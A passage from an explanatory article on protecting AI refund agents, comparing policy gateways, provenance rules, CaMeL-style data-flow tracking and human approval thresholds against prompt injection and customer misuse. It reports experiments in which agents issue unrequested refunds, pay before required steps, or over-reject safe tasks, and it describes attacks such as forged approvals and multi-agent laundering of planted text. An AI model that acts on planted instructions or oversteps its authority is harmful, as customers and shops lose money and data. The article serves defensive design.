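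The result for legitimate calls is weaker. Zero refusals in ten calls is compatible with a true refusal rate of about 26%, which would mean wrongly refusing 21 of the shop's 83 refunds a day. Mellafe Zuvic also wrote the program, the policy and the prepared attacks, and nobody else has yet reported trying to break it.

### Checks against the shop's own records

*LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026), designed for customer-service agents, comes closer to the checks a refund needs, because its rules connect one record with another. Ordinary code copies every record the agent retrieves into a typed store, the ledger. Before any call that changes something, further code checks the call against the ledger. The 12 rules for the retail tasks require, among other things, that the order belongs to the authenticated customer, that the shop has delivered it before accepting a return, and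 that the refund goes to a payment method in the retrieved records.

These checks can also help honest customers. When a call breaks a rule, the agent may learn which rule and which record conflict, and can then correct itself. The model Kimi K2.5 completed 70.6% of the retail tasks in a single try, up from 57.5%. But in telecom support its rate fell from 90.8% to 76.5%, and two other models also did worse there. Customers in the telecom tests could change the shared records themselves, which may have left the ledger out of date.

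Uddin and colleagues did not test their code against attackers, and two of their design choices would worry a shop that expects them. The code doesn't check read-only calls, so an agent could still look up a stranger's address. It also treats a missing record as no violation unless a rule demands explicit evidence, whereas ScopeGate would refuse the call.

A shop also has to decide where the checks run. They protect only the calls that pass through them, so a forgotten route to the payment program would bypass them all. A check inside the payment program covers every route, but a company with dozens of tools would then have rules scattered through dozens of programs. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, gives this as a reason for putting the rules in a gateway in front of all the tools, in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*. The product became generally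 available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). It denies every call that no rule permits. It also uses the rules to hide from the model any tool that they would always refuse, but this does not replace the check on each call.

AWS's rules separate facts by source. In one example, a customer qualifies for a discount only with a certain membership tier and a large enough order quantity. The tier comes from the login token, where the model can't alter it. The quantity comes from the model's call, so the rule can only restrict it to permitted values. In the shop, the customer's identity would come from the login token, and the order number and amount would come from the model's call.

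### Who writes the rules

Mellafe Zuvic rules out using a model to write any part of the policy that defines what the check allows, even though a model could do it faster than a person. If planted text can change the account in a payment call, and the same model also lists the accounts that may receive payments, the text can change the list as well, and the check will approve the attacker's account. The rule also covers indirect use of a model's output, and it applies whether someone prepares the policy in advance or software refreshes it during a conversation.

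That requirement also means that no agent can be allowed to write to the fields that the check reads. The shop takes its list of allowed orders from its database. If the front end can edit the field that records an order's owner or payment card, the list contains a model's output. The check also relies on a model's output if it accepts a manager's approval from a case note that an agent wrote.

Other designs give models some part in the rules:

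- AWS lets an administrator describe a policy in ordinary language, and a model translates it into Cedar, the company's policy language. Automated reasoning then looks for mistakes, such as a rule that permits everything or one that can never apply.
- In *ToolFence* (2026), an isolated model drafts limits for each task. It receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and ordinary software overwrites some of its answers so that it can't widen its own authority.
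- In *MetaPermit* (2026), a model describes each call by choosing from a restricted set of attributes, such as whether the recipient fits the user's request. Fixed rules then decide, and a malformed answer leads to a refusal.

AWS's use of a model to write the policy seems reasonable, because the model works from an administrator's description before any customer has written anything. AWS's checks can prove that two rules conflict, but a person still has to read the policy, because it can be consistent and wrong if, for example, the administrator meant £50 and the model wrote £500.

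*ToolFence* protects a user whose assistant might read a malicious document. It fits a shop less well, because the request its isolated model reads may come from the attacker. *MetaPermit* is harder to attack than a model that simply answers "allow" or "deny", because planted text has to produce a whole combination of attributes that some rule permits, rather than one wrong word. But the model choosing the attributes still reads the planted text, so *MetaPermit* is less certain than a lookup in the order records.

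### Rules about where a request came from

Checking the values in a call can't catch an instruction planted by a third party if it asks for something the customer is allowed to do. SEAgent, the access-control layer that Ji and colleagues built after their smart-lock demonstration, checks where the instruction came from. It uses mandatory access control, in which the system sets rules that the programs it governs cannot relax.

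SEAgent works in three stages:

1. Before the system runs, people and a language model label its parts. A label records, for example, whether an agent comes from a verified source, whether a tool returns unfiltered outside text, and how much damage a tool could do.
2. During a task, SEAgent draws a graph of which agents and tools have passed information to one another.
3. Before each tool call, it compares the graph with its rules. One rule denies any path, however long, that leads from an unverified agent to a tool above the lowest level of sensitivity.

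In the smart-lock case, SEAgent blocked the unlock action because the path to the door ran from the unverified search agent through the trusted lock agent. It did not need to check whether the lock agent's reasoning was sound.

On AgentDojo, a common set of injection tests, 39.1% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and none succeeded against SEAgent. Ji and colleagues measured false alarms on API-Bank, a separate benchmark of ordinary tasks. The rules wrongly stopped 5.1% of tasks that used three or more tools and none that used one or two. In both wrongly stopped tasks, the agent used information from Wikipedia, which was labeled "unfiltered", and then tried to save a health record or book an appointment.

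SEAgent's memory component selects what an agent remembers from earlier exchanges. In a test with it switched on, the share of correct calls in two-tool tasks fell from 74% to 50%, although results for other tasks improved slightly. Ji and colleagues also tested systems with several agents, but without enforcing the rules, so those results don't show how many legitimate tasks the rules would block. They tested the confused deputy attack in only one case study.

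SEAgent would probably not stop the stranger's refund. The shop built its own front end, so the front end would be labelled "trusted", and the request came directly from the logged-in customer. None of the published rules matches that path, and SEAgent allows a call when no rule matches. Relabelling the front end as unverified would block the refund, but it would also block every legitimate one. A rule can test a value against a fixed pattern, but that test can't check who owns an order. SEAgent is better suited to stopping the planted complaint that tries to start a refund while an employee reads messages, which an ownership check would miss.

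### A forged approval

A company might instead have one agent review each action and sign an approval, so that the paying agent knows the approval is genuine. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested how much protection such a signature gives. They built a chain in which a supervisor assigned each task, a researcher gathered information, a validator approved or rejected the action, and an executor carried it out on a sandboxed store of 1,000 email records. The sandbox let them see whether an attack had changed any data.

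The executor could require a signed token that was valid for one use on one task, and could look up the action in a separate policy without relying on the validator. Of the 60 tasks, 24 were unsafe.

In the more severe attack, Safin and colleagues replaced the validator with a routine that forged approvals and held the secret key that signs the tokens. Without the checks, every unsafe action went through. With both checks, none did, even though the validator remained fully compromised. They also tried each check alone:

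| Checks in force | Unsafe actions carried out |
|---|---|
| Neither | 100% |
| Signed token | 100% |
| Separate policy | 0% |
| Both | 0% |

The attacker had the key and could sign any approval, so the token added no protection. A signature shows who approved an action but not whether the policy allows anyone to approve it. The trusted account in Google's repository failed in much the same way, because the second agent checked only which account had posted the request. Tokens are still useful against an attacker without the key, but Safin and colleagues did not test that case.

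In a second attack, a retrieved document falsely claimed that someone had already approved the task. The validator approved no unsafe actions, even without the executor's checks, but the false claim led it to reject 49% of the safe tasks. An extra model that removed such claims before the validator read them cut that figure to 7%. The validator then approved 4% of the unsafe tasks, which the executor's policy stopped. If a reliable check follows the reviewing agent, a shop can make that agent less strict so that it rejects fewer requests from honest customers.

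The zeros are weaker evidence than they seem, because the policy in the main experiment was the answer key that the researchers used to grade the tasks, so it could not be wrong. A second policy, which they wrote without using the answers, gave the same protection, but they had also written the tasks. The experiment used only one language model, and the researchers ran the tests of separate checks once. It shows that a correct policy contains a compromised reviewer, but not how often companies get their policies right.

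### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

SEAgent records which components have exchanged information. Data-flow tracking follows individual values. A well-known example is CaMeL, a 2025 design based on an idea of Simon Willison's. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and nothing else. It writes a short program that fixes which tools the agent will call and under what conditions.
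2. A quarantined model reads untrusted text, such as an email, and returns a value, such as a summary. It has no tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and keeps track of which data each value came from.
4. Before a tool call, the interpreter can apply a policy. It might refuse, for example, to email private data to somebody who has no right to read it.

In CaMeL, planted text in an email can't add a payment to the program, because the privileged model finishes writing the program before anything opens the email. The text can still change a value the program uses. Ji and colleagues tested a homeowner's request to give door access to a daughter, whose ID was in a recent message. A planted message supplied a different ID, and CaMeL followed its plan correctly but gave the attacker access. A policy on where the ID may come from could have prevented this, but someone has to write that policy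 beforehand.

CaMeL also assumes the user is trustworthy. In the shop, the attacker is the user, so the privileged model could write a program that refunds the stranger's order, and CaMeL would run it. Data-flow tracking protects customers from third parties' text, but the shop needs to add an ownership rule to stop customers from misusing the agent.

The guarantee can also fail when several agents each use CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked an orchestrator to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. One agent fetched the records from a database that contained a planted instruction, and the orchestrator put the resulting summary into its request to a notification agent. Until then, CaMeL had treated the text as untrusted. Every agent followed its own rules, but the notification agent treated the orchestrator as its user. Its privileged model therefore treated the whole request as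 trusted and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

The repair, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into an instruction and data. The interpreter blocks anything from a tool's output from entering the instruction, and the receiving agent's privileged model never reads the data. This goes further than a form with fixed fields, because software enforces the separation.

They measured attacks on one benchmark and completed tasks on another, with five models:

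| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Drop in completed tasks, all models | Drop for the two strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | None | None |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% | 21.6 points | 13.4 points |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | About 25 points | About 14 points |

Multi-CaMeL adds little overhead to CaMeL, but CaMeL's own overhead is high. The privileged model has to plan every step before it has seen any result, and support conversations rarely follow a plan made in advance. The average attack success rate also hides large differences between models. Without protection, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5. A shop that already uses a strong model would take on much of the overhead for a benefit that this benchmark can't measure. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) found a similar problem with one part of AgentDojo, where all 105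 attacks failed against both CaMeL and a newer design even with their policies switched off.

Tracking can also miss influence. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that when a program skips a step, CaMeL doesn't mark any value as untrusted as a result, even though the skip itself can convey information. FIDES, a similar system, attaches secrecy and trust labels to an agent's data, according to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026). In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai and Wen (2026) argue that untrusted text can affect an agent without any words being copied, through a paraphrase, a changed decision or a memory from an earlier session. Their tool, NeuroTaint, detected more of these connections than a system modelled on FIDES, but it works on records of past activity, so it could help a shop explain a wrong refund but not prevent it.

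A shop can apply the useful part of this work to refunds without planning whole conversations in advance. *ToolFence* lets a policy require that a value come from a particular field of a particular tool's result. The shop could require that the refund amount come from the price field of the order record, so that neither the customer's message nor the front end's summary could supply it.

### What a fixed rule cannot decide

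Suppose the attacker stops asking for a stranger's money and instead claims that the £40 parcel arrived broken. Every check passes because the login is genuine, the order belongs to the customer, the card is the one used to pay, and the order has not been refunded before. But whether the refund is right depends on the parcel's condition, which the shop's database does not record.

Code can check whether a damage claim includes a photograph or courier's report and whether it was made within seven days of delivery. It can't establish that the photograph shows this parcel or that the customer didn't break the contents. A model can judge the photograph, but then the customer controls the evidence it relies on. CaMeL has the same weakness. If its program contains a branch that pays when the photograph shows damage, a false photograph can make the program take that branch without altering the plan.

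Stettler and colleagues recorded a milder version of the problem. In the $1,200 test, their capped system made nine refunds of exactly $500 that nobody had asked for. All nine were wrong, even though they were within the cap. The system lacked information about whether the customer had agreed to a partial refund or a manager had approved one.

Sometimes a shop can replace a judgment call with a check of recorded steps. In another of their tests, company policy allowed a refund only after the agent had offered the customer an extension and then a credit. Agents with every tool available and no enforced order paid too early in nine of 30 trials. When the software blocked payment until it had recorded the earlier steps, none did. This check could confirm that the agent had made the offers, but not that it had made them fairly.

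The shop could also require customers to return damaged goods, so that a warehouse employee records their condition before the payment program pays. The shop would then not have to rely on the customer's word, but postage and inspection could cost more than a cheap item is worth. For small amounts, the shop may prefer to believe the customer and limit the number of unsupported claims per account. The ownership check still limits the payout on a false claim to the price of the customer's own order.

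### Approval above a threshold

A person can review larger claims, but this works badly if they have to approve everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission before running commands. When the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous one, only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

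Anthropic had a reason to publish a result that reflected badly on human reviewers, because it was replacing these approvals with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had less to lose, since they weren't working on their own projects. Still, ordinary users of the product approve 97% of such requests. Willison (2026) wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, but he accepted that constant requests for approval don't produce safe behaviour. He also noted that the automated check would have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. That check relies on a model's judgment, so it can't replace an ownership check.

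The same data suggests that people are more useful reviewing plans than single permission requests. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its single requests. People may review more carefully when they get fewer, more important questions, though plans also give them more to disagree with.

The threshold determines how much time the shop's employees spend approving refunds. If an employee needs five minutes to look into each refund, approving all 83 a day would take nearly seven hours. If only refunds above £200 need approval and there are four of those a day, the work takes 20 minutes. An attacker can split a large claim into several small ones, so the threshold has to apply to a customer's recent total, which the payment program should keep. AWS's gateway can add up amounts and count actions, but AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that it does so within one session, and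 the caller chooses the session's identifier. If each new chat starts a new session, both the total and the count return to zero.

An approval also has to apply to one exact action. In an example from AWS, an agent may sell shares only if an approval within the past hour named the same stock and number of shares. A refund approval should name the order, the amount and the card, and the payment program should compare all three with the final call. Otherwise, an agent could obtain approval for one refund and issue another. Zhou and Zhang add that an approved action can wait in a queue until the facts behind the approval have changed, which is a reason for approvals to expire.

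The employee who approves a claim can be misled too, so they should see the order record and the customer's own words as well as the agent's summary. No employee has to approve claims below £200, so the shop will pay some people whose parcels arrived intact. It can estimate that loss by inspecting some of these claims, and adjust the threshold accordingly.
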